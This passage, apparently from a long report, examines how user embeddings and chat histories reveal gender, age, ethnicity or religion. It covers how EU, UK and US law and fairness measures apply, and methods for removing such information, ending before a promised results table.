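These are weighted F1 scores. The language model was far better than the conventional classifier at guessing country, but only slightly better at guessing age. For most people whose gender or country it guessed correctly, it gave the right answer from at most the first 10 per cent of the history and never changed it.

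The result for country may partly reflect place names, since a question about a bus route in Lagos would make the country obvious. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed the names of places and organisations or only counted them. Many of the Brazilians were also identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese.

The model was much less accurate for women than for men, which the weighted score for gender doesn't show. It correctly identified 89 per cent of the men but only 50 per cent of the women, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 76 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for always guessing "man". The model didn't correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

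Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of the model's explanations. The model often treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user lived in the United States. In one run, it guessed a country outside the study 124 times, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but these stereotypes fit the errors.

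For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers compared ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories. YouTube searches predicted religion best, with an F1 score of 0.83, and chat logs predicted how people had voted best, with an F1 score of 0.52. Chat logs can therefore be used for the kind of profiling that search histories already make possible.

### Harm from wrong guesses

A wrong guess can harm someone as much as a correct one. In the example of a religious minority that makes up 2 per cent of a million users, the ordinary probe would flag about 16,800 members and 156,800 other people. A government that used the list to decide whom to watch would mostly watch people outside the minority. Those people would have no obvious way to find out they were on the list, and they may find it hard to prove that they don't hold the minority's beliefs.

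Errors also mostly affect people who are unlike others in their group. In the first section's example, every probe would assign the same gender to Eli and to a woman with identical ratings. Zaman and Garimella found a similar pattern among women who asked technical questions. They warn that companies could use such predictions to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, but they didn't check whether any company does.

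More accurate probes would reduce these errors, but they would also expose more people who chose not to disclose the attribute. To avoid both harms, a company must limit who makes such inferences and what they may do with them.

### When an embedding is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A user embedding is almost always personal data for the platform that creates it, because it summarises what one person has done and the platform stores it with an account number so that it can treat that person differently from others. Replacing the name with a code doesn't change this. In the European Data Protection Board's draft, an advertising company that knows people only by pseudonyms still holds personal data, because it uses those pseudonyms to choose each person's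 advertisements.

Embeddings that are personal data for a platform may not be personal data for a company that receives them. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, the EU's authority for failing banks had sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The Court of Justice held that coded information isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. The authority still had to tell the commenters about the recipient, because the comments were personal data in its own hands when it collected them. By the same reasoning, a platform that plans to share embeddings with a partner should tell its users, even if the partner can't identify anyone.

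The EDPB's draft sets three tests for calling data anonymous:

- No combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link a person's record to other data about the same person.
- Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from the data.

User embeddings will usually fail the first test, because two people rarely have the same 64 decimal numbers. Failing one test doesn't by itself make data personal, but the company must then investigate whether it is. The brain-scan results show how embeddings can fail the other two tests.

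For the third test, the EDPB suggests checking whether the inference would work equally well if the person's record were missing from the original data. If a bank learns from old loans that certain customers tend to default, and applies that pattern to a new applicant, the inference doesn't make the old records personal data about that applicant. A probe's weights resemble the bank's rule, since they describe a pattern among many users. Applying those weights to Ana's embedding is different, because the resulting guess relies on Ana's own history.

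The model may also contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A matrix factorisation model would not normally qualify as anonymous, because its parameters include a vector for every user. An encoder that computes embeddings from new histories does not store these vectors, so a company would have to test what the encoder had memorised.

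### Whether an attribute nobody has inferred is "revealed"

Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing personal data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a company's legitimate interests are not one of them. Gender, age and region are not on the list, so an embedding that encodes only these falls outside Article 9, though the rest of the GDPR still applies.

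If a company runs a probe for ethnicity and stores the predictions, Article 9 very probably applies. It is less clear whether it applies when a company's embeddings encode ethnicity but nobody has tried to predict it.

On a broad reading, Article 9 already applies, because the embeddings make the inference possible. Three judgments of the Court of Justice support this:

- In C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian law required some people in publicly funded posts to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. The Court held that publishing the name could reveal sexual orientation indirectly, because readers could deduce it.
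- In C-252/21 (2023), Meta had linked Facebook accounts to visits to other websites and apps, which could include dating sites and political parties' pages. The Court held that it didn't matter whether the information revealed was correct, or whether Meta was trying to obtain it.
- In C-21/23 (2024), the Court held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies were health data, even though it was only probable that customers were buying them for themselves.

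On a narrow reading of Article 9, data reveal sensitive information only once someone infers it or at least sets out to. In these cases, a person could understand the sensitive information directly from a partner's name, a website or a medicine, but a reader can't interpret the numbers in an embedding without a probe and other people's labels. The broad reading could also make Article 9 cover almost all personal data, since surnames, addresses and film ratings all predict ethnicity or religion to some extent.

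Regulators have given this view some support. In its 2021 guidelines on social media targeting, the European Data Protection Board wrote that holding data from which someone could infer sensitive attributes doesn't automatically make Article 9 apply. But it described a company as outside Article 9 if the company draws no such inferences and has also taken measures to prevent them. The United Kingdom's regulator, applying a law derived from the GDPR, has advised that whether the data is covered depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately.

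| Situation | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings encode ethnicity, but nobody has run a probe | Article 9 applies | It doesn't, at least if the company prevents such inferences |
| The company predicts ethnicity and stores the guesses | Article 9 applies | Article 9 applies |
| An advertising model learns to use a direction that predicts ethnicity, but nobody has labelled it | Article 9 applies | Unclear, because nobody intended the inference |
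| Embeddings encode only gender and age | Article 9 doesn't apply | Article 9 doesn't apply |

The judgments fit the broad reading better when a probe is accurate and labels are easy to get. The Court has rejected intention as the test, and all three rulings are more recent than the Board's 2021 guidelines. But none of them sets a minimum level of accuracy. It would be a large step to extend them from a partner's name to a probe that raises the estimated chance that someone belongs to a minority from 2 to 10 per cent.

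In C-252/21, the Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9 covers the whole set. An embedding mixes everything it encodes in the same numbers. Under the broad reading, if those numbers reveal ethnicity, a company would need explicit consent or another exception for every use of them, including recommending films. X's recommender raises the same problem, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that it encodes political positions.

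### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several of the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission wanted to take account of *EDPS v SRB*. The change could have made it easier for a partner to argue that the GDPR doesn't cover the coded embeddings it receives.

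The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has rejected that change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position the Council agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data. A Council working paper describes a different approach, which would move the test of what means are reasonably likely to be used from the GDPR's introductory recitals into a binding article. Data-protection regulators had also opposed the new definition.

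The proposals for sensitive data would matter more for a company whose embeddings encode ethnicity. The Commission proposed relaxing Article 9 for the development and operation of AI systems, and White reports that the Council's version allows sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the regulators wanted a clearer scope for the exception for "incidental or residual" sensitive data. An embedding that encodes ethnicity by accident might qualify, but the company would have a weaker case if it knew about this and kept using the embedding.

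A leaked draft of the package would have limited much of Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive attribute directly, which would have favoured the narrow reading. The Commission left that limit out of the published version. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In late October 2026, Parliament had not yet agreed on the position it needs before final negotiations can start, so the existing rules remained in force.

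### Advertising rules and California

The disagreement over "revealing" also affects advertising. Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, even with the user's consent. Under the broad reading, a platform couldn't use embeddings that reveal ethnicity or religion to choose advertisements. Under the narrow reading, the ban would mainly apply to platforms that sort users into such groups on purpose. Platforms may still use gender and age, but Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors.

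California's privacy law deals with inferences more explicitly. It defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers are entitled to see these inferences on request, even if the business generated them itself, though it needn't reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. An amendment in force since 2025 adds that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This wording may well cover user embeddings.

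California law, like the narrow reading of Article 9, makes purpose part of the test. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as data revealing ethnic origin or religion. This right applies only if the business collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about them. A company that used embeddings only to recommend films could try to argue that the right doesn't apply, even if a probe could predict religion from the embeddings. It could no longer argue this if it ran the probe to build profiles of its customers.

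## What encoded demographics mean for fair treatment

A platform can treat groups of users unfairly without anyone guessing any user's gender or ethnicity. If user embeddings encode gender, a model that uses them may work less well for women than for men, or show women fewer job adverts, even if its builders never gave it users' gender. The accuracy of the best possible probe limits how differently such a model could treat the two groups, but the actual difference depends on the decisions the model makes.

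### Four kinds of harm

The word "unfair" covers several problems, and each needs a different measurement.

| Harm | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service | Women get less suitable music recommendations than men | Quality of the recommendations for each group |
| Stereotyped suggestions | A woman who has shown no interest in true crime keeps getting true-crime podcasts | Recommendations to women and men with similar histories |
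| Unequal access | Fewer women than men see an advert for a well-paid job | Share of each group that sees the advert |
| Uninformed reuse | A credit team uses embeddings built for music, unaware that they encode ethnicity | What the embeddings encode, then the decisions of each new model |

Different recommendations for women and men are not necessarily unfair, because they may reflect what people want. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates tests that only compare two lists of recommendations from tests that estimate how much each user benefits. Benefit is closer to what matters, but it is harder to measure. Platforms usually estimate it from clicks, which depend partly on what the platform chose to show.

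### Worse recommendations for women

Most of the evidence on quality of service comes from music recommendation. In *Investigating Gender Fairness of Recommendation Algorithms in the Music Domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) tested several algorithms on Last.fm listening records and found significant differences in how well they performed for women and men. Resampling the training data narrowed the differences only slightly.

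*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) summarises a study of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend hits more often than people's listening justifies. Every personalised algorithm tested except SLIM intensified this bias for women. In another study it summarises, accuracy varied among listeners with unusual tastes. Fans of hard, energetic music got the least accurate recommendations, while fans of ambient music got slightly more accurate ones than mainstream listeners did.

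Neither music study shows that gender information in the embeddings caused the differences. A simpler cause may be a lack of data. In the music data of Ganhör and colleagues, women had listened to fewer tracks than men on average, so a recommender had less data per woman to learn from, and removing gender from the embeddings would not change that.

### Sports, true crime and podcast embeddings

Beattie and colleagues looked for stereotyped associations in the Spotify podcast recommender from the first section. They compared the embeddings of 9,500 women and 9,500 men with those of sports podcasts, which have mostly male listeners, and true-crime podcasts, which have mostly female listeners. They applied four methods to two versions of the recommender, one with gender as an input and one without.

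The simplest method was a PCA map, on which women and men formed separate clusters in both versions. But the map included only the 200 women and 200 men whose embeddings matched the gender direction most closely, so it provides little evidence of how far apart ordinary users are.

Beattie and colleagues also tried three ways of finding that gender direction. The difference between the women's and men's averages worked, and so did the weights of a linear classifier. A direction from PCA on randomly paired women and men failed one of the significance tests, and they advise against using this method unless there is a good reason for each pairing.

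They also gave each podcast a score:

score = average cosine similarity to women − average cosine similarity to men

A positive score means that the podcast lies closer to women's embeddings. They added up the scores in each genre and compared the totals.

| | Gender among the inputs | Gender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Total for true crime | 90.9 | 74.0 |
| Total for sports | −521.3 | −406.6 |
| Difference between the totals | 612.3 | 480.6 |
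| Difference between the genre averages, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Leaving gender out reduced the difference between the totals by 22 per cent, but the scores also became less spread out, so the last row hardly changed. Relative to that spread, the recommender still separated the two genres by gender almost as strongly as before.

Beattie and colleagues attribute most of the difference to sports podcasts, whose total is nearly six times as large as that of true crime. But a total also depends on how many podcasts a genre contains. When they averaged each genre's similarity to the gender direction instead, the figure for sports was only 1.7 times as large as the one for true crime. The results also depend on how the direction is calculated. After they left gender out, the association between true crime and women rose when measured with the direction from a classifier trained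 on a random sample of users, but fell when measured with the difference between averages.

Finally, they applied classifiers trained to tell women's embeddings from men's to podcasts. The more female a podcast's audience was, the more often the classifier labelled it "female". Leaving gender out made these labels less accurate for podcasts with mostly male listeners. Among podcasts whose audience was about 60 to 70 per cent men, the share labelled "male" fell from 72 to 52 per cent. The new classifier labelled more podcasts "female" overall, so a shift in its threshold may explain the drop.

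Women do listen to more true crime, so even a recommender that served everyone well would learn that association. Beattie and colleagues see the harm in pushing people towards gendered listening they would not otherwise take up. The embeddings alone can't show whether this happens, and none of the four methods examined the lists the recommender produced.

In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), a language model labeled 50 features that an autoencoder had extracted from a shopping recommender. Six of them responded to products such as dresses, lingerie and women's shoes. This shows that the recommender distinguishes women's clothing from other products, but it is only indirect evidence of the buyers' gender.

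### Job adverts and reused embeddings

Stereotypes do more damage when a system distributes opportunities. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job adverts on Facebook and targeted the same audience each time. Facebook's delivery system showed the adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90 per cent male, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85 per cent female. The researchers could not see Facebook's embeddings, so the experiment shows unequal access but not which part of the system caused it.

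An embedding can bring the same problem into another team's system. Beattie and colleagues warn that a team might carefully leave gender out of its own data and still add it back by using podcast embeddings as an input. The team that makes the embeddings can't check decisions that nobody has designed yet, but it can estimate how unequal those decisions could be.

### The largest gap a decision can have

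Demographic parity means that a decision goes to every group at the same rate. The parity gap is the difference between the rates. Suppose a lender uses only user embeddings to decide, and approves a share *w* of women and a smaller share *m* of men. Anyone could turn the approvals into guesses about gender by guessing "woman" for everyone who is approved and "man" for everyone who is refused. These guesses would be right for a share *w* of women and 1 − *m* of men, so their balanced accuracy would be

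(*w* + 1 − *m*) / 2 = (1 + gap) / 2

If the lender favoured men, the guesses would go the other way round. The best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of *B*, and no set of guesses can beat it. Therefore

gap ≤ 2*B* − 1

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) contains a proof of this kind. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) confirms that the limit is exact. A lender that approved precisely the people whom the best attacker labels as women would have a gap of 2*B* − 1.

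If an attacker reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.70, a gap of at least 40 percentage points is therefore possible. The table applies the formula to earlier results.

| Embeddings | Balanced accuracy for gender | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, gender not an input (Beattie and colleagues) | About 82% | At least 64 points |
| Films (Escobedo and colleagues) | 69.8% | At least 40 points |
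| Music (Escobedo and colleagues) | 67.0% | At least 34 points |
| The 64-number example | 84%, the best possible | 68 points |

In the last row's example, the colours on a map would probably look mixed, yet a decision based on the embeddings could favour one gender by 68 points.

The first three rows use "at least" because a better attacker might exist. For the same reason, a weak attacker's failure does not show that the embeddings are safe. In the section on measurement, a linear probe did no better than chance on two groups whose embeddings differed only in how spread out they were, but a non-linear probe was right about 85 per cent of the time. A decision based on those embeddings could therefore have a gap of about 70 points. The formula also doubles the sampling error. With 100 women and 100 men in the test set, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so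 the figure of 40 points has a margin of about 13.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, found a way to calculate a true upper limit. Their method sorts people into a small number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same embedding. Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The best attacker guesses "woman" in cell A and "man" in cell C, and either guess works equally well in cell B. This attacker's balanced accuracy is 60 per cent, so no decision can have a gap of more than 20 points. With real data, the shares are estimates, so the method adds a margin for sampling error. The drawback is that a later model can't distinguish between people in the same cell. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) instead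 limits the gap through mutual information, a measure of how much an embedding reveals about an attribute.

All these limits apply to decisions that use the embedding alone. If the lender also has applicants' names or postcodes, the gap can be larger.

A small gap between groups can be serious when the benefit is rare. Suppose a platform shows a job advert only to users whose scores are most "male" in the 64-number example. If the advert reaches 14 per cent of men, it reaches about 0.1 per cent of women. The gap is about 14 points, but a man is about 140 times as likely to see the advert. For rare benefits, a company should report the ratio between the rates as well as the difference.

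The actual gap will usually be smaller than the limit, because most decisions won't use the embedding in the most unequal way, and some won't use the gender information at all. The limit is most useful to a team that releases embeddings for others to use. A lender with a working model can measure its actual gap by counting approvals.

### What equal rates cost

Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of "yes" decisions across groups, can force a model to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the error rates for two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A base rate is the share of a group for whom "yes" is the right answer, such as the share of applicants who would repay a loan.

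Suppose 90 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men would repay. Under parity, the lender approves the same share of each group. If that share is 80 per cent, at least 10 per cent of women must be refused although they would repay, and at least 10 per cent of men must be approved although they wouldn't. If it is 90 per cent, the lender might make no mistakes about women but must make them about at least 20 per cent of men. A group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its approval rate and its base rate, the share who would repay. With equal approval rates, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 20 points, the difference between their base rates. Allowing the approval rates to differ by 5 points would lower that minimum to 15.

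The theorem does not depend on group size, so a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority. If one group makes up 5 per cent of applicants and all 20 points of error fall on it, the lender is wrong about 20 per cent of that group but only 1 per cent of all applicants.

Parity may reduce accuracy much less than the theorem suggests, because real models already make mistakes. If a model is wrong about 15 per cent of each group, its two error rates add up to 30 points. That is already above the minimum of 20, so the theorem doesn't require any further loss of accuracy. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports a method that reduced gender differences in film recommendations and made the recommendations more accurate. That result comes from one dataset, but it shows that fairness and accuracy don't always conflict.

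The base rates may also be unfair. If managers have promoted fewer women than they should have, a model that reproduces the promotion records scores well on accuracy but repeats the managers' bias. Requiring parity makes the model disagree with those records more often, and the extra disagreements count as errors even though they could correct the bias.

Some people prefer other definitions of fairness for this reason or because they want decisions to stay accurate. One alternative requires both groups to have equal error rates among people who would repay and among people who wouldn't, which a perfect model would satisfy. But Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova showing that when base rates differ, an imperfect yes-or-no model can't meet this requirement and also make its approvals and refusals equally reliable for both groups.

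### When demographic information helps

Parity suits benefits that nearly everyone wants, such as loans, but it makes much less sense for film recommendations, where treating everyone the same can mean serving a minority badly.

Suppose men make up 90 per cent of a platform's users, nine in ten men prefer war films, and nine in ten women prefer romances. If everyone gets the same list of war films, parity is perfect, but the list suits 90 per cent of men and only 10 per cent of women. If each person's list matches their taste, everyone gets suitable films and the parity gap is 80 points. By the same formula in reverse, a gap of 80 points means that anyone could guess users' genders from their embeddings with a balanced accuracy of at least 90 per cent. The platform therefore can't serve both groups this well with embeddings that hide gender.

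This argument supports learning people's tastes, but it doesn't show that a recommender should receive their gender as an input. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022) tested that in *Gender In Gender Out* by training the same kind of recommender with and without users' gender and comparing the top 50 recommendations. Their accuracy measure gives more credit for suitable items near the top of the list.

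| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Change in the number of different items recommended |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 845 users | +17% | −15% |
| MovieLens, 5,755 users | −2% | −14% |
| Last.fm, 836 users | +5% | −14% |

Adding gender improved accuracy on the two small datasets and slightly reduced it on the larger one. On all three, the system recommended a narrower range of films or artists, as one would expect if it relied more on group averages. The accuracy figures combine women and men, so it's unclear whether accuracy improved for the smaller group.

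Slokom and colleagues also tried to predict gender from the recommendation lists alone. They report a weak but consistent signal because their classifier always beat the baseline of guessing the most common gender. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the baseline is low. Their score averages the F1 for women and men, so always guessing "man" scores only about 0.42 on MovieLens, where the F1 for women is then zero. Guessing at random, but in proportion to the number of men and women, would score about 0.50. Without gender as an input, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on the three datasets. With it, the scores were 0.53, 0.50 and 0.51. An AUC would show more clearly whether the lists reveal gender.

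Storing demographic information separately from the model, to check how the model treats people, is easier to justify. A lender that doesn't know applicants' ethnicity can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups or tell whether a correction has worked. Regulation B, the main US rule on fair lending, generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. Auditors therefore often guess race from surnames and addresses. As explained in the first section, such guesses can make a gap look much smaller than it is.

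Meta has used demographic estimates to correct its own advertising system. After a settlement with the US Justice Department in 2022, it built a tool that compares the people who see a housing advert with everyone who was eligible to see it, and changes the delivery if the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race. A company needs some demographic information to do this, but it can store that information separately, limit who sees it and keep it out of the embeddings.

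### Proxies and bias testing in EU law

EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A lender can discriminate indirectly without intending to. The law covers ethnicity in employment, education, housing, and goods and services. For religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, the EU-wide rules cover only employment and training.

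A 2015 judgment of the Court of Justice, *CHEZ* (C-83/14), shows how this applies to proxies. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read easily, but at an ordinary height elsewhere. The practice depended on the district, not on any customer's ethnicity. The Court held that it could still be discrimination, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage. By the same logic, a rule based on an embedding could discriminate by ethnicity even against people whose ethnicity a probe would guess wrongly.

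To prove such a case, the person complaining would have to show that the rule put a group at a disadvantage, and a successful probe alone would not show that. The probe could help explain how the disadvantage arose, and an equally accurate model with a smaller gap would make the original harder to justify.

Testing for ethnic bias usually requires the kind of data that the GDPR restricts. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems an exemption. These systems include ones that target job adverts, select applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet several conditions:

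- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- The provider limits reuse, secures the data and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why the processing was necessary.

The exemption doesn't cover an ordinary film recommender, because that isn't a high-risk system. Companies don't need it to test for gender or age bias, since neither attribute is on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but they still need an ordinary legal basis. The restriction on sharing could cause problems when one company makes the embeddings and another makes the decisions, because the company with the ethnicity labels can't simply pass them on.

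In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exemption to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems built by others. It also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. A company that wants to rely on the exemption therefore has to check which version applies on the date of its test.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The American counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment requires intent, so a lender that deliberately used embeddings as a substitute for race would be committing it. If the lender used them only because they predict repayment, a challenge would normally have to rely on disparate impact.

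The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact doctrine since Executive Order 14281 of April 2025. The biggest change for lenders came on 21 July 2026, when a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, traces the earlier wording to 1977. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the CFPB expects lower compliance costs, though it had no data to estimate the savings, and accepts that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

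Other agencies have made similar changes. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

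In January 2026, the housing department, HUD, proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules, and it added further proposals in August. Even if it removes them, people will still be able to sue. NLIHC's *Memo to Members* notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it by changing a regulation.

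HUD (2026) argues that the civil-rights law governing its funding prohibits only intentional discrimination. It also argues that disparate-impact rules push organisations into conduct the Constitution forbids, because organisations have to measure outcomes by race to avoid liability and may then adjust decisions to make those outcomes more equal. This objection has some force against a lender that sets a different approval threshold for each race. It is weaker against a lender that measures a racial gap in outcomes and then drops an unnecessary input for everybody, because that lender applies the same rule to all applicants.

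The CFPB's rule also restricts some lending programmes that address documented racial disparities. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360 (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

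State law may still apply to a lender whose embeddings lead to unequal approvals. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce civil-rights protections in lending, housing and employment. A nationwide lender that stops measuring racial gaps because the federal rule has changed could therefore miss evidence that a state might use against it.

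## Removing demographic information and checking that it is gone

Engineers can try to remove demographic information before a model learns its user embeddings, during training, or afterwards. Several methods reduce the accuracy of a standard attacker, a model trained to predict the attribute from the embeddings, to close to chance while lowering recommendation quality by only a few per cent. But some of these methods fail when researchers try a different kind of attacker, and an attribute that seems erased overall can still be predictable among users with the same tastes.

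### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training pairs the recommender with a classifier that tries to predict gender from the user embeddings. The classifier learns to predict better, while the embeddings change to make its task harder. Resheff and colleagues did this for gender and age at the same time in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. Each training step changes a user's embedding *p*ᵤ as follows:

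*p*ᵤ ← *p*ᵤ − α(∂*R*/∂*p*ᵤ − λ Σₖ ∂*A*ₖ/∂*p*ᵤ)

*R* is the recommender's error, *A*ₖ is the classifier's error on attribute *k*, and α is the size of the step. The minus sign before λ moves the embedding in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If λ is zero, the update is the same as in ordinary training.

The table shows results for 6,040 MovieLens users. The last column is the share of users whose most recently watched film, excluded from training, was among the recommender's top ten suggestions.

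| Embedding size and λ | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Final film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers, λ = 0 | 77.0% | 41.3% | 3.05% |
| 10 numbers, λ = 0.1 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 2.88% |
| 50 numbers, λ = 0 | 77.8% | 44.9% | 2.65% |
| 50 numbers, λ = 0.1 | 72.2% | 34.6% | 2.22% |
| 50 numbers, λ = 1 | 86.0% | 70.3% | 2.22% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 71.7% | 34.7% | |

With ten numbers per embedding, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of predicting both attributes to the level of guessing. The fall from 3.05 to 2.88 per cent amounts to about ten users. With 50 numbers and a larger λ, the embeddings revealed far more than before. Resheff and colleagues suspect that training became unstable. The update rule makes this possible because it rewards embeddings that make the current classifier confidently wrong. If that classifier is reliably wrong, a new one can be right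 by swapping the labels.

In the paper's tests of other classifiers on the ten-number embeddings, none was noticeably more accurate than always guessing "man". But plain accuracy can miss gender information. A decision tree, for example, was right for 64 per cent of users, while a tree that labelled 72 per cent of users "man" at random would be right for only 59 per cent. Some gender information may therefore have remained, or the tree may just have guessed "man" more than 72 per cent of the time.

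Ganhör and colleagues applied the same idea to a variational autoencoder, a recommender that compresses each user's history into an embedding and then reconstructs the history from it. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*, explain that an extra decoder tries to predict the attribute from the embedding while the encoder learns to defeat it. In the notation above, the recommender minimises, and the attackers maximise,

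*R* − λ Σₖ *A*ₖ

where *R* now includes the autoencoder's usual penalties. For several attributes, Escobedo and colleagues added one attacker for each. *LEGO* (2025) objects that such methods adapt poorly when privacy requirements change. If a company decides to hide country as well as gender, it has to add an attacker and train again.

Resheff and colleagues also prove that a recommender must reveal demographics if it is accurate enough, but the accuracy required is extreme. Suppose 68 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men watch a certain film. Knowing someone's gender then removes only a tenth of the uncertainty about whether they watch it. The theorem would apply only to a recommender that predicted who watches the film with about 99 per cent accuracy. The proof therefore does not support the paper's broader conclusion that any meaningful recommender leaks demographics.

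### When the training attacker fails but a new one succeeds

An attacker's accuracy can fall to chance during adversarial training even though the representations still contain demographic information. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on social media posts while an attacker tried to predict the writers' demographics. After the attacker's accuracy had fallen to chance, they trained a new classifier on the trained networks' representations of the same posts, and it did substantially better than chance. They found this for several tasks, datasets and demographic attributes.

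The attacker used in training has a harder task than a real attacker because the representations keep changing in response to it, so what it learns soon goes out of date. A new classifier can be trained on fixed representations.

### Making the groups match after training

Adversarial training requires control over how the recommender learns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, instead changed finished embeddings, using only the embeddings and the users' genders. They minimised

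*D*(θ) + α‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ contains the original embeddings of all users and θ the altered ones. *D* measures how distinguishable women and men are, and the second term keeps the embeddings near their original values so that recommendations stay good.

They tried two versions of *D*. The user-to-user version adds up the squared distances between every woman and every man, which pulls all of them together. The distribution version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two groups as wholes:

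MMD² = average similarity of two women + average similarity of two men − 2 × average similarity of a woman and a man

The similarity of two users falls with the distance between their embeddings, following a bell curve as in t-SNE. If similarity averages 0.5 for two women, 0.5 for two men and 0.4 for a woman and a man, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. With this measure of similarity, MMD² is zero only if women and men have the same distribution of embeddings, which is a stronger condition than having the same average.

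To test both versions, the researchers trained a neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict gender from the altered embeddings. They used two film datasets and one music dataset, with two recommenders for each. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same group's repeat of these experiments. The table gives the range of AUC over the six combinations of dataset and recommender.

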